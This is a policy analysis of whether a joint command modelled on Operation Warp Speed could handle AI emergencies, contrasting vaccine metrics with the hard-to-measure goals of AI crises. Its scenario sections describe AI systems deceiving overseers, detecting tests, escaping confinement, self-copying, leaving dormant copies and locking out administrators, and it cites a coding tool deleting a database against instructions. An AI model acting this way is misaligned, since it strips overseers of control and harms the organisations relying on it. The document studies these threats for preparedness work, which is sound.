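# Could a Joint Command Modeled on Operation Warp Speed Run an AI Emergency Response?

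## What was Operation Warp Speed, and what counts as an AI emergency?

Operation Warp Speed was the United States program that paid for, coordinated and distributed COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 and early 2021. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Defense Department ran it together. Hall and Packard (2022), in *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group*, an account from the defense side of the program, quote a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who ranked it among the greatest public health achievements of modern times. That reputation makes it a natural model for other crises, including one caused by advanced AI. The model is a joint command, meaning two or more departments under one leadership, with shared staff and one line of report to the president.

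President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, two months after declaring a national emergency over Covid-19. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Introduces ‘Warp Speed’ Leaders to Hasten Covid-19 Vaccine* (2020) noted that a whistleblower was then accusing the administration of having no plan.

Operation Warp Speed was meant to shorten vaccine development, which ordinarily takes ten years or longer. The fastest vaccine before 2020, against mumps, took more than four. Companies work through animal studies, three phases of human trials, large-scale manufacturing and FDA review more or less in sequence, partly to limit their losses. The later phases are especially costly, and companies use the results of each phase to decide whether to pay for the next. Operation Warp Speed ran many of these steps at the same time. Factories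 started production during trials, and the government bore much of the loss if a vaccine failed. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020) states that this "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk."

Officials also backed several vaccines in case some failed. They picked 14 promising candidates from more than 100 vaccines in development, and six companies eventually received contracts. The six relied on three technologies, two of which had never been used in an FDA-licensed vaccine. Each company's first production order was for 100 million doses.

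| Company | Technology | First production order | Status at the end of January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorized December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Authorized December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | $1 billion | In final-phase trials |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | In final-phase trials |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | In final-phase trials |
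| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | Still in earlier trials |

The program's cost depends on the date and on whether one counts contract values or legal commitments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020), the contracts for the six vaccines had an estimated value of at least $18 billion by October 15, 2020. The government had legally committed at least $10 billion of that by then. Commitments reached about $13 billion at the end of December and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021.

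### How the two departments divided the work

Health Secretary Alex Azar and Defense Secretary Mark Esper oversaw the program. Below them, Moncef Slaoui, a former executive of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, served as chief adviser on vaccine development and manufacturing. General Gustave Perna, who directed the Army Materiel Command, was chief operating officer and handled logistics, supply and delivery. The secretaries put the partnership in writing on June 5, 2020, three weeks after the announcement.

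On paper, health experts led vaccine development, while defense experts worked with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other parts of HHS on supply, production and distribution. The division was less clear in contracting. HHS made the earliest development awards, to Janssen, Moderna and Sanofi, in March and April 2020, before the program existed. The Defense Department later signed the large production orders on behalf of HHS, according to *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. About $8.8 billion of the first $13 billion went through "other transaction agreements", flexible deals that are exempt from some federal purchasing rules.

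Besides contracts and trucks, the Defense Department supplied engineers, logisticians and operations staff. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants, and military logisticians worked inside the supply chain to spot shortages early. Uniformed staff ran an operations center with a meeting every morning, where companies, agencies and states could raise problems directly with the program's leaders. By December 2020 officials had also applied the Defense Production Act to 18 supply contracts. The law lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

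The military's role grew over time. GAO's *COVID-19 HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) describes a second memorandum, from April 2021, that put defense officials in charge of three of the program's five lines of work, including vaccine development. The Defense Department had 76 officers assigned to the program in September 2021. HHS generally did not assign a fixed number of officials, but hundreds contributed.

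### What the program had achieved by January 2021

The best-known goal is 300 million doses by January 2021, but the official wording changed. The launch announcement, quoted in KFF's *President Trump Discusses U.S. Efforts To Develop COVID-19 Vaccine*, promised only "substantial quantities" by that month. The HHS fact sheet of June 2020 promised 300 million doses by then. By December, the updated edition of HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* still gave 300 million doses as the goal, but with "initial doses available by January 2021." Politicians' forecasts shrank too. Good Morning America's *COVID-19 vaccine rollout falls short of expectations, raising questions about 2021 timeline* recounts that Trump cut the estimate to 100 million doses in the fall, and that Azar later said 40 million doses would be ready and 20 million people vaccinated by the end of the year. Sources also differ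 on the unit. Hall and Packard give the original objective as 300 million regimens, enough for every American, whereas 300 million doses of a two-dose vaccine would cover only half as many people.

The program did better scientifically than many had expected. The FDA authorized two vaccines for emergency use in December 2020, the first less than seven months after the program's launch and both less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. No earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as fast. Both vaccines were about 95 percent effective in trials.

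Operation Warp Speed missed its target of 300 million doses by the end of January 2021. By December 30 the government had distributed about 12.4 million doses, and health workers had given about 2.8 million people their first dose, according to GAO's *Vaccine Distribution, Supply Chain, Testing Still Present Challenges in Federal Pandemic Response* (2021). Companies had released 63.7 million doses by January 31, about a fifth of the target, program officials told GAO for its report *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Output then tripled, from an average of 8 million doses a week up to mid-February to 24 million a week by late March, when the total reached 226 million. At that rate, companies would have released the 300 millionth dose in the second half of April, nearly three months late.

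The last step, getting doses from warehouses to patients, went worst. State and local officials told GAO that they often did not know how many doses would arrive or when. Federal planners had dealt mainly with the states, and some local health departments and clinics took no part in the planning exercises. In January, Azar widened the group eligible for early vaccination before more doses were available, and local officials had done little or nothing to prepare for the change.

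It is harder to tell how much credit the joint command itself deserves. Pfizer, the first company to win authorization, took no federal money for development. The government helped it by guaranteeing to pay for authorized doses on delivery and by giving it priority for supplies. Moderna relied far more on public funds, but it began its first human trial on March 16, two months before the program existed. Hall and Packard cite an estimate that the program's vaccines and treatments had prevented 1.1 million deaths in the United States by November 2021. But they are judging their own program, and the estimate covers only the effect of the medicines, so we can't tell from it how many of those lives a slower or differently organized effort would also have saved. They acknowledge that the program had the advantage of never being short of resources, because the White House and Congress fully supported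 it.

The Biden administration dropped the name Operation Warp Speed on January 20, 2021 but kept the partnership. In April the departments renamed it the HHS-DOD COVID-19 Countermeasures Acceleration Group, and the health secretary took responsibility for its overall direction (GAO 2021). By September the government had acquired enough vaccine for 373 million people. The group dissolved on December 31, 2021 and handed its work to HHS, which still lacked staff for some of the work the military had been doing.

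### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is a fast-moving threat of serious national harm in which an AI system is the cause or the main instrument. A gradual loss of jobs to automation may do great harm, but it would not qualify because it leaves time for ordinary legislation. An attack in which an AI system finds and exploits weak points in a power grid would qualify, but not one whose planners only used a chatbot to edit their emails.

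Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, that build the most capable AI models. They train a model by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, to improve its output. The weights are stored in a file that can be copied, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without its developer. Compute refers to the chips and data centers used to train and run models.

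In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked through three scenarios to see how well the federal government could detect and respond to them. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is difficult or impossible. In this scenario, a company under competitive pressure uses a new model to automate much of its AI research, and early estimates suggest the research is now moving ten times faster. Tests show that the model is close to being able to deceive the scientists overseeing it and can find holes in the software confining it. The safety staff fear that it will soon break out and copy itself to a distant data center. Some employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to call.

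In the second scenario, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, users get around the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons. The developer is the source of the danger in the first scenario but the victim of a crime in the second, and in the third it has already released the model to the public.

The scenarios rest on five assumptions, including that AI systems able to do AI research could sharply accelerate progress and that developers may be unable to control the goals of the systems they build. Wasil and colleagues do not assign probabilities to these assumptions. They argue that a threat only has to be plausible to justify preparing for it, which is how governments already treat terrorism and pandemics. Their recommendations include emergency drills, written plans for particular scenarios, clearer duties for each agency,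 and an AI emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's security advisers. Such a unit would be much smaller than Operation Warp Speed, which had billions of dollars to spend and its own contracting staff, so a joint command needs a stronger case.

### What would have to carry over

Anyone who wants to apply the vaccine model to an AI emergency must first show four things. One is that the response has a deliverable, a concrete result by which to judge success. Operation Warp Speed's deliverable was vaccine doses. Officials could count them, and a regulator decided whether each vaccine was good enough to use. Even though the target changed, an auditor could still say in January 2021 that the program had missed it, and by how much.

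A joint command also requires a suitable pair of agencies. HHS knew vaccines and had long-standing ties to the companies that made them. The Defense Department had planners, logisticians and contracting officers available, and neither department could easily have done the other's job.

The command would need either power over private companies or their willing cooperation. Operation Warp Speed had a good deal of cooperation in 2020 because the government was offering to buy what the companies wanted to sell. A command that told a frontier developer to switch off its most valuable product would be asking the company to act against its commercial interest.

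The last requirement is enough time. Nearly seven months passed between the launch of Operation Warp Speed and the first authorized vaccine, and the departments took three weeks to sign the memorandum that set up their partnership. If a model can copy itself from one data center to another, responders might have less than three weeks to act.

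## When does the Operation Warp Speed model work for other problems?

Since 2020, people have called for an Operation Warp Speed for Alzheimer's disease, carbon removal, shipbuilding and advanced AI. The National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* (D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, 2024) sets out criteria for deciding which problems suit the model and explains, in economic terms, why the program's design worked.

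The researchers treat Operation Warp Speed as a mission, meaning a government-led program that pursues one defined result by a deadline, with central leadership and money for several attempts at once. To find earlier examples, they asked a chatbot for large US government projects with a tangible goal and a deadline. They then removed obvious misfits, such as the New Deal, and projects that cost less than $1 billion in 2023 dollars.

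Eleven programs remained. Seven were innovation missions, which develop a new technology. They include the Manhattan Project ($37 billion), the Apollo program ($177 billion) and the Human Genome Project ($7 billion). The other four were infrastructure missions, which spread existing technology across the country. They include the interstate highways and the work to stop computers from failing at the start of 2000 ($183 billion).

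We can't use this list to estimate how often missions succeed. It includes the Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, which cost $63 billion and never put a missile shield into space. The year-2000 repairs are the closest match to an AI emergency response because they were defensive and involved software, but everyone knew the deadline years ahead.

### Five criteria for choosing a problem

D'Souza and colleagues' first condition for using the model is a problem of national importance that the government is willing to treat as a top priority. Covid-19 was costing the United States an estimated $26 billion a day, so an $18 billion program would have paid for itself by ending the pandemic one day sooner. They cite an estimate that the vaccines prevented 235,000 American deaths in their first ten months. At the official value of $11.3 million per life, that is worth $2.7 trillion. Hall and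 Packard cite a far higher estimate, but even this one puts the benefit at about 150 times the program's cost, if all of the benefit is credited to the program.

The problem must also be urgent, with losses that mount from week to week. Otherwise, it is cheaper to try the most promising idea first and pay for the next only if the first fails, using what was learned from it. Many missions also have a deadline after which success loses most of its value, as a vaccine does once the pandemic is over. Agencies and companies tolerate exceptions to their normal rules when a problem is urgent, though not for long.

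A mission makes sense only where the work needs an unusual amount of coordination between agencies and companies. If a single agency could solve the problem with its ordinary procedures, a command over several agencies would add expense and bring little benefit.

Many popular candidates fail on the next criterion, a well-defined technological goal. Vaccine makers knew in advance what the FDA would require. The underlying science also has to be fairly mature. The Defense Department and NASA rate maturity by technology readiness level, from 1 for basic research to 9 for technology in everyday use. D'Souza and colleagues put mRNA vaccines at about 6 or 7 just before the pandemic, and they consider the middle of the scale best for an innovation mission. During the Second World War, a US commission produced a licensed flu vaccine in under two years because scientists had been doing the preparatory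 research since the 1930s. Crash programs against anthrax in the 1940s failed because scientists understood the disease much less.

Their last criterion is that the commercial market must fall far short of what society needs. One study put the social value of early vaccine capacity at $5,800 per course of vaccination, while the United States paid no more than $40. Companies also gain little from speed, since they can charge much the same price this year or next.

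### Why the program spent so much on so many vaccines

D'Souza and colleagues identify five design features that helped Operation Warp Speed succeed: very large funding, a varied portfolio, a willingness to back long shots, a mix of grants and purchase contracts, and strong leadership. They call funding perhaps the key feature, because the others depend on it.

The case for spending heavily starts from a simple loss function. If *x* is what the government spends and *H(x)* is the harm it still expects at that level of spending, the total loss is

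*L(x)* = *x* + *H(x)*.

The best budget is the one at which another dollar would prevent one dollar of expected harm. Each dollar above that amount wastes at most a dollar, but each dollar below it can allow far more than a dollar of harm, because in a crisis the expected harm, *H(x)*, climbs steeply as the budget shrinks. A government that is unsure of the right amount should therefore err on the high side. D'Souza and colleagues draw this curve only as an illustration and do not estimate it.

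To explain the portfolio, they use an earlier model of 20 leading Covid-19 vaccines. Suppose the government can back four. The four most promising each have a 28.8 percent chance of success. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴ = 74.3 percent.

But three of the four use the same technology, an inactivated virus, and all three would fail if that technology did not work against Covid-19. Allowing for shared failures lowers the chance to 63.1 percent. Swapping one of the three for an mRNA vaccine raises it to 65.8 percent, although the mRNA vaccine has only a 21.6 percent chance on its own. Backing all 20 candidates raises it to 87.3 percent. The last candidate adds only 0.2 percentage points, but that is worth $2 billion if a successful vaccine is worth a trillion dollars.

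The same logic supports building factories before anyone knows whether a vaccine works. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that having the program's manufacturing capacity three months sooner was worth $390 billion to the United States.

D'Souza and colleagues also compare two ways to pay companies. "Push" funding covers the cost of trying, usually through grants, while "pull" funding pays only for success. If two vaccines each cost $1 billion to develop, and one has a 50 percent chance of success and the other 10 percent, the second company will take part only if success would bring it at least $10 billion. If the government has to offer both companies the same prize, it would pay $6 billion on average (60 percent of $10 billion), whereas grants to both would cost $2 billion. But companies that receive grants may inflate their costs or pursue pet projects. D'Souza and colleagues cite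 a proposal for the government to cover about 85 percent of costs in advance and make the rest depend on results.

Leadership is the hardest feature to assess. Slaoui and Perna could make most decisions without asking permission, and they could move money away from failing candidates. The teams working on Covid-19 drugs and tests also had two leaders each, one for science and one for operations, but they had less money and looser coordination. Their record was mixed. The testing program helped bring more than 840 million tests to market, but the virus soon evolved in ways that weakened the antibody treatments. This suggests that having two leaders is not enough by itself, though the changing virus might have weakened those treatments under any management.

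### Alzheimer's disease and carbon removal

D'Souza and colleagues reject a full mission for Alzheimer's disease, mainly on economic grounds. A cure would earn its maker enormous profits without government help. The disease is not infectious, so treating one patient does not protect others, and new cases arrive steadily. Congress provided $3.8 billion for research in 2023 through ordinary legislation. D'Souza and colleagues would still borrow parts of the model, such as grants for neglected lines of research and faster clinical trials.

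Former health secretary Alex Azar also opposes a "Warp Speed for Alzheimer's", but for a different reason. In an interview published by Statecraft, an Institute for Progress newsletter, he argued that the program was about execution, not discovery. In 2020, scientists already had more than 100 vaccine candidates. They also knew that people could recover from Covid-19 by producing antibodies, so they had good reason to think a vaccine was possible. The remaining task was to do known things faster. Alzheimer's researchers still disagree about what causes the disease, so a similar program would not yet have known steps to speed up.

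Azar says he would support a Warp Speed program if researchers settled the cause and only trials and manufacturing remained. D'Souza and colleagues would presumably still object that drug companies had every reason to do that work themselves. Azar takes this objection seriously elsewhere in the interview, saying the government should first ask whether a product would appear without its help. A mission therefore suits the model only if the science is ready and the market is failing to use it.

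D'Souza and colleagues think carbon removal does pass. Removing a ton of carbon dioxide from the air gives the world an estimated $190 in benefits but earns almost nothing for whoever pays for it. The result is also easy to specify. They suggest removing a billion tons a year by 2030, at less than $100 a ton, and six billion tons a year by 2050. They expect this to take investment on the scale of the climate spending Congress had authorized for the decade, which was more than half a trillion dollars.

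This verdict seems to stretch their own standard of urgency, which excludes problems "looming on a distant horizon", because much of the damage they cite would come toward the end of the century. Robertson and Wu (2023) are more doubtful in *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. They would use the model only where most of the people and organizations involved agree on an urgent, specific goal and the technology has reached at least level 5 on the readiness scale. They warn that some climate problems may be too politically divisive.

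### Which parts of the model can other programs copy?

According to the Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), other programs could copy four features: a clear commercial goal, federal money to reduce companies' risk, coordination across the whole government, and faster regulation. The model suits cases where the government asks companies for something explicit, narrow, and achievable without a major scientific breakthrough. It would do little to help develop a new kind of smartphone, because nobody knows in advance what customers will want.

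The essay says Operation Warp Speed used military logistics and parallel manufacturing to meet the particular demands of Covid-19, and that later programs might not need either. On this view, a joint command with the Defense Department is optional. Azar disagrees, saying the program would not have happened without the department or his friendship with Defense Secretary Esper, who took his call on a weekend and offered him everything the department had. But he also says the country can't count on such friendships, and he wants a written playbook for merging departments in a crisis.

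The Institute for Progress warns against using an ordinary task force whose members keep representing their own agencies. Operation Warp Speed's leaders discouraged staff from mentioning their home agencies in meetings. Each vaccine had its own team of government and industry specialists, and every agency except the FDA had to inform the team's leader before contacting the manufacturer.

These accounts agree on much, but they are not independent. Two of the four researchers who wrote the NBER study work at the Institute for Progress. The institute also co-hosted the conference where Azar spoke and an earlier one that supplied the material for Robertson and Wu's memo. The accounts all draw mainly on a single success, so their criteria may include some features that were present in 2020 but did not contribute to that success.

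### Applying the conditions to an AI emergency

An AI emergency would easily meet most of the NBER criteria. It is urgent and nationally important by definition. It would also need close coordination. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes how organizations that plan their responses separately can duplicate work, adopt incompatible procedures or leave gaps. Market incentives also fall short, because a developer whose model causes a disaster would bear only part of the damage.

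The harder criterion to meet is a well-defined goal, which depends on mature science and a known end product. Four practical conditions also mattered in 2020: room for several attempts at once, few capable firms, political backing, and prompt funding. The accounts above don't list the number of firms as a condition, but Operation Warp Speed could hardly have given every product its own team if there had been hundreds of manufacturers. By 2010 the US vaccine industry had shrunk to four major companies, according to American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed*.

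| Condition | Covid-19 vaccines | AI emergency | What is settled and what is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science near ready | Yes. An mRNA vaccine had already done well in an early human trial. | Partly. Engineers know how to repair software, but nobody has a proven way to regain control of an AI system that resists. | Open: which tasks can use proven methods |
| Known end product | Yes. The product was a vaccine that met FDA standards. | Doubtful. Stolen weights, an escaped model and a biological attack call for different results. | Open: whether one measurable goal can cover them |
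| Several attempts at once | Yes. One success would have been enough. | Partly. Teams can try rival tools, but many steps may all have to work. | Open: whether containment can survive a failed step |
| Few capable firms | Yes. Six companies received contracts. | Yes, while a frontier developer still controls the model. No, once others have copies. | Settled by existing facts |
| Political backing | Yes. The president and both parties in Congress supported the program. | Partly. The president has made AI a priority, chiefly to keep the US ahead. | Priority settled. Open: support for forcing companies to act |
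| Money without delay | Yes. Congress had already approved pandemic relief. | Uncertain. The emergency could be over before Congress votes. | Open: whether money and contracts could be ready beforehand |

Some proposals for AI do have a definite product. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to bring AI systems up to the highest of several defined security levels. The Institute for Progress' *Operation Patchlight* (2025) is a plan to use AI to secure the open-source code in hospitals, power grids and banks. Both would prepare the country for an emergency but would not be a response to one already under way.

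The science is less mature for faults inside the models. The Institute for Progress' *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot to deal with models that might suddenly refuse requests or attack allies. Part of the money would go to assessing existing tools and identifying what is missing. Much of that work is still discovery by Azar's standard.

The portfolio argument is also weaker for AI. With vaccines, the country would still have had one if five of the six candidates had failed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rates how much governments would need particular capabilities, such as containing a model or mobilizing institutions, in a range of AI crises. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so lacking any one of them would defeat the response. Biological scenarios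 depended on far fewer, and existing institutions could already supply some of what biological and cyber crises required. These findings are tentative because the research team assigned the ratings itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list.

If a response depended on 12 steps, each with an independent 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all 12 would work would be 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. Giving every step an equally good and independent backup would raise that to about 97 percent. Trying several approaches at once could still help, but the command would need backups at every step. Those backups might also share a weakness, as the inactivated-virus vaccines did, and an AI system that adapts to the response could defeat several of them together.

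Overreacting to an AI threat could also do more harm than overspending on vaccines did. Overspending on vaccines mostly wasted money, but shutting down data centers unnecessarily would waste money and harm everyone who depends on them, so doing too much is no longer clearly safer than doing too little.

The most favorable condition is the small number of capable firms. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye notes that the leading researchers work in a small group of private labs. But Laye wants a program to build more powerful AI sooner, with the government setting goals and coordinating computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites pandemic vaccine coordination as a precedent for the opposite purpose, a worldwide system for halting dangerous AI training.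 Since the same program can inspire both plans, its appeal seems to lie largely in its speed, which does not settle what a command should produce. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* defines the work more fully, but it lists five functions, including shared safety rules and highly secure government data centers, whereas the vaccine program had one product.

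The president backs a coordinated federal AI effort. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that he said would coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). He also promised to protect Americans' interests, but he did not say what powers the force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It is uncertain whether political support would extend to ordering companies to stop work.

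Funding could be the easiest condition for an AI emergency response to meet, or it could make the response fail. A crisis obvious to everyone might free up funds, as the pandemic did. Azar recalls telling his planners to "take money off the table", because Congress had already spent about $2 trillion on Covid-19 relief. He doubts the program would have survived a separate request to Congress. Around 2005, he had tried to get $7.1 billion for pandemic flu preparations and failed, even with help from congressional leaders, because there was no crisis. Operation Warp Speed also signed contracts in as little as three weeks instead of the usual six months, according to American Affairs. Even three weeks could be too slow for an escaped AI model unless the government had signed the contracts beforehand.

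## Does an AI emergency have one measurable goal?

The main objection to a joint command for AI emergencies is that it would have no measurable goal comparable to vaccine doses. Robertson and Wu doubt for a similar reason that the vaccine model would work for curing cancer. Almost everyone wants a cure, but they consider the goal too broad because cancer takes many forms, each with its own research problems. "AI emergency" may be similarly broad, since it covers both a stolen model and an engineered virus.

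### What the dose count did for the vaccine program

The leaders of Operation Warp Speed could work backward from the number of people they wanted to vaccinate. Hall and Packard list seven critical tasks, including signing production contracts before trials had finished, assembling kits of needles and other supplies, and building computer systems to track doses. Each task clearly served the goal. Without needles, for example, the vaccines would have been useless, so the program ordered supplies for 1.15 billion vaccinations.

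The goal also gave leaders a way to choose between vaccines. According to Robertson and Wu, a candidate advanced based on early data on whether it worked, its chances of meeting the benchmarks for a large trial, and how efficiently factories could make it.

Operation Warp Speed could easily follow its progress once it had the right data. In May 2020 no federal system could track vaccines across the country, so the program built one, called Tiberius. By mid-February 2021 states and other partners were reporting about 1.5 million vaccinations a day to federal systems, on average less than 60 hours after each injection.

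A countable goal also made shortfalls clear. Pfizer halved its forecast of worldwide production for 2020, from 100 million doses to 50 million, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2021). Operation Warp Speed had been relying on Pfizer for more than two-thirds of the vaccines it expected late that year. Health Secretary Azar's deputy chief of staff said Pfizer had concealed the truth, while Pfizer said it had been fully open. Because the goal was counted in doses, they could dispute who had known what but not the size of the shortfall.

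It is less clear that the goal ended disputes between agencies. The Institute for Progress describes a later project to develop a vaccine against many variants of the coronavirus, in which US Customs delayed one research group's animal trial by holding up its monkeys. Customs officers had no particular reason to hurry, and the institute concludes that someone needs the authority to tell them to, even if that means breaking normal procedure. A shared goal would justify such an order but would not give anyone the authority to issue it. American Affairs credits Warp Speed's temporary staff with having no interest in building bureaucratic empires, though it also calls the program's bureaucratic history "complex and contested."

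The dose count also did not determine when the command should stop. Hall and Packard say the command had delivered enough vaccine for every American by mid-2021. But it kept going because its mission had grown to include boosters, vaccines for children, donations to other countries and the distribution of treatments. By the end of the year, it had delivered 582 million doses at home and 150 million abroad.

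The joint command closed because the two departments had agreed in writing on how it would end. Their memorandum set five criteria for completing the mission and four for handing the work to HHS, and it set a target date of the end of 2021. The spread of the Delta variant threatened to delay the handover, but on December 7 the deputy secretaries decided that the key transition tasks were complete. An AI command could copy this arrangement even without a numerical goal such as a dose count, provided its leaders could define what would make the mission complete.

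### What would officials count in an AI emergency?

Wasil and colleagues describe their three scenarios in enough detail to ask what officials would count in each, who would count it, and what would mark the end, although they did not design the scenarios to find a measure of success.

In the loss-of-control scenario, the tenfold speedup in the company's AI research is a useful warning, but slowing the research would not make an escaped system safe. Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development of the model, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts, all within the first 48 hours. Inspectors could check the first two at the company's offices and data centers. If the model had not yet escaped, a command could know within days whether it had met this immediate goal.

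The later steps would take weeks to years and are much harder to measure. Wasil and colleagues expect the government would probably nationalize the most dangerous research and seek an agreement with China, or try to limit China's access to chips if no agreement were possible. They don't say when the emergency would be over, and a treaty might need enforcing indefinitely.

If the model had already escaped, the natural measure would be the number of copies still running. The developer and cloud companies would have to search for them, perhaps with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing advanced AI models. But the model in the scenario can recognize when someone is testing it, so any test results could be misleading. The FDA did not have this problem with vaccines, because a virus can't change its behavior to mislead the people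 running a trial. Earlier versions of the same AI also designed most of the security and oversight tools that the developer relies on.

Even an accurate count of zero running copies might not mean the danger was over. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which stops an AI system from operating freely, from "threat neutralization", which removes the threat. A contained system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when officials relaxed their restrictions. Gruetzemacher therefore wants the threat eliminated before the restrictions end. That is sensible, but it makes the end of the emergency depend on a search for hidden copies, which can never prove that none are left.

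In the theft scenario, officials would want to know how many groups held the stolen weights. Intelligence agencies would have to find out, but a thief could easily copy the file again. Wasil and colleagues focus on prevention because nobody can "unrelease" the weights, and they see few options after a theft besides an agreement among everyone who has a copy. Before a theft, the government could lock down the data center or disrupt the suspected attacker's hacking operations. The measure of success would then be that no theft occurred, but that might be because security was good or because the attacker never tried. The work would also have no natural end, since the weights would need protection for as long as the model was dangerous.

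The bioweapons scenario has the most familiar measures once an attack has happened, because health agencies could count infections, deaths and vaccine doses. The command could then work much as Operation Warp Speed did in 2020. Before an attack, there would be little to count. In the scenario, the safeguards fail within a few months of the model's release, and suppliers' screening may not recognize the new pathogens. Wasil and colleagues again concentrate on prevention, including rules on which models companies may release. Even after one outbreak ended, the model would still be in circulation, and someone could use it to start another.

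Officials may not even agree on when an emergency has begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organization RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Wasil and colleagues suggest writing "red lines" into response plans. Those would help a command start on time, but they would not define what it had to achieve.

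### Could damage in dollars serve as the measure?

One way to compare very different crises is by their economic cost. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) took this approach to loss of control in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios that explained in some detail how the harm would happen. Only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

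They rate each scenario on severity, which is how many people the event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting the harm means both preventing the AI system from doing more damage and stopping whatever process it has already set off. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes from falling, without having to stand the fallen ones back up. An emergency command could reasonably define success this way, since repairing the damage could take much longer.

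Stix and colleagues then distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. In one real case, an AI coding tool deleted a company's database after users had told it not to change anything.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

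Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in damage. They started from a 2011 federal risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so the line could reasonably have been far lower.

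To place a scenario on their scale of 0 to 100, they use the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion).

Scores range from 0 for a cost of $1 to 100 for a cost of $550 trillion. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points, so the $1.4 billion line is at 62. The table gives their cost estimates and the scores calculated from the formula.

| Outcome of the scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
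|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and steals billions to bribe and intimidate people | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant gradually makes people more anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI systems managing the power grid cause long blackouts | $2.3 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| A military AI misreads Chinese maneuvers and sets off regional fighting | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
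| A security AI locks out administrators, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons worldwide | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| People shut down an automated production network, causing decades of hardship | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| An AI system releases a virus that kills about 30 percent of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
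| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

The scale has a serious weakness as a guide for a command because its persistence score adds no information. The published scenarios give little detail about how long the harm would last, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity, and the two scores are identical in every scenario. A command would need an independent measure of persistence to know whether it had stopped the harm.

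The estimates are also very uncertain. For the security AI that locks out administrators, they range from $1.3 trillion to $25.4 trillion, depending on which of two hurricanes is used for comparison. The extinction figure is the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that values each life at $50,000. At the official US value of $11.3 million per life, 8 billion deaths would come to about $90 quadrillion, more than 160 times the extinction figure. The logarithmic formula also compresses the differences between outcomes, so a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 scores only 11 points below extinction.

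A costly incident may also not be urgent. The email assistant exceeds the $1.4 billion threshold because Stix and colleagues assume that it gives an anxiety disorder to an additional 1% of American adults. But people take years to notice the pattern, which leaves plenty of time for ordinary regulation. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control more generally can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to tell when people lost control.

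A dollar threshold might still help the president decide whether an incident is big enough to justify a joint command. It would be much less useful for running one, because economists can estimate the full damage only afterward, and estimating how much the command helped would require guessing what would have happened without it. Stix and colleagues offer the scale as a way to classify scenarios and acknowledge that economic impact may not be the best measure.

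### Planning for abilities instead of a single goal

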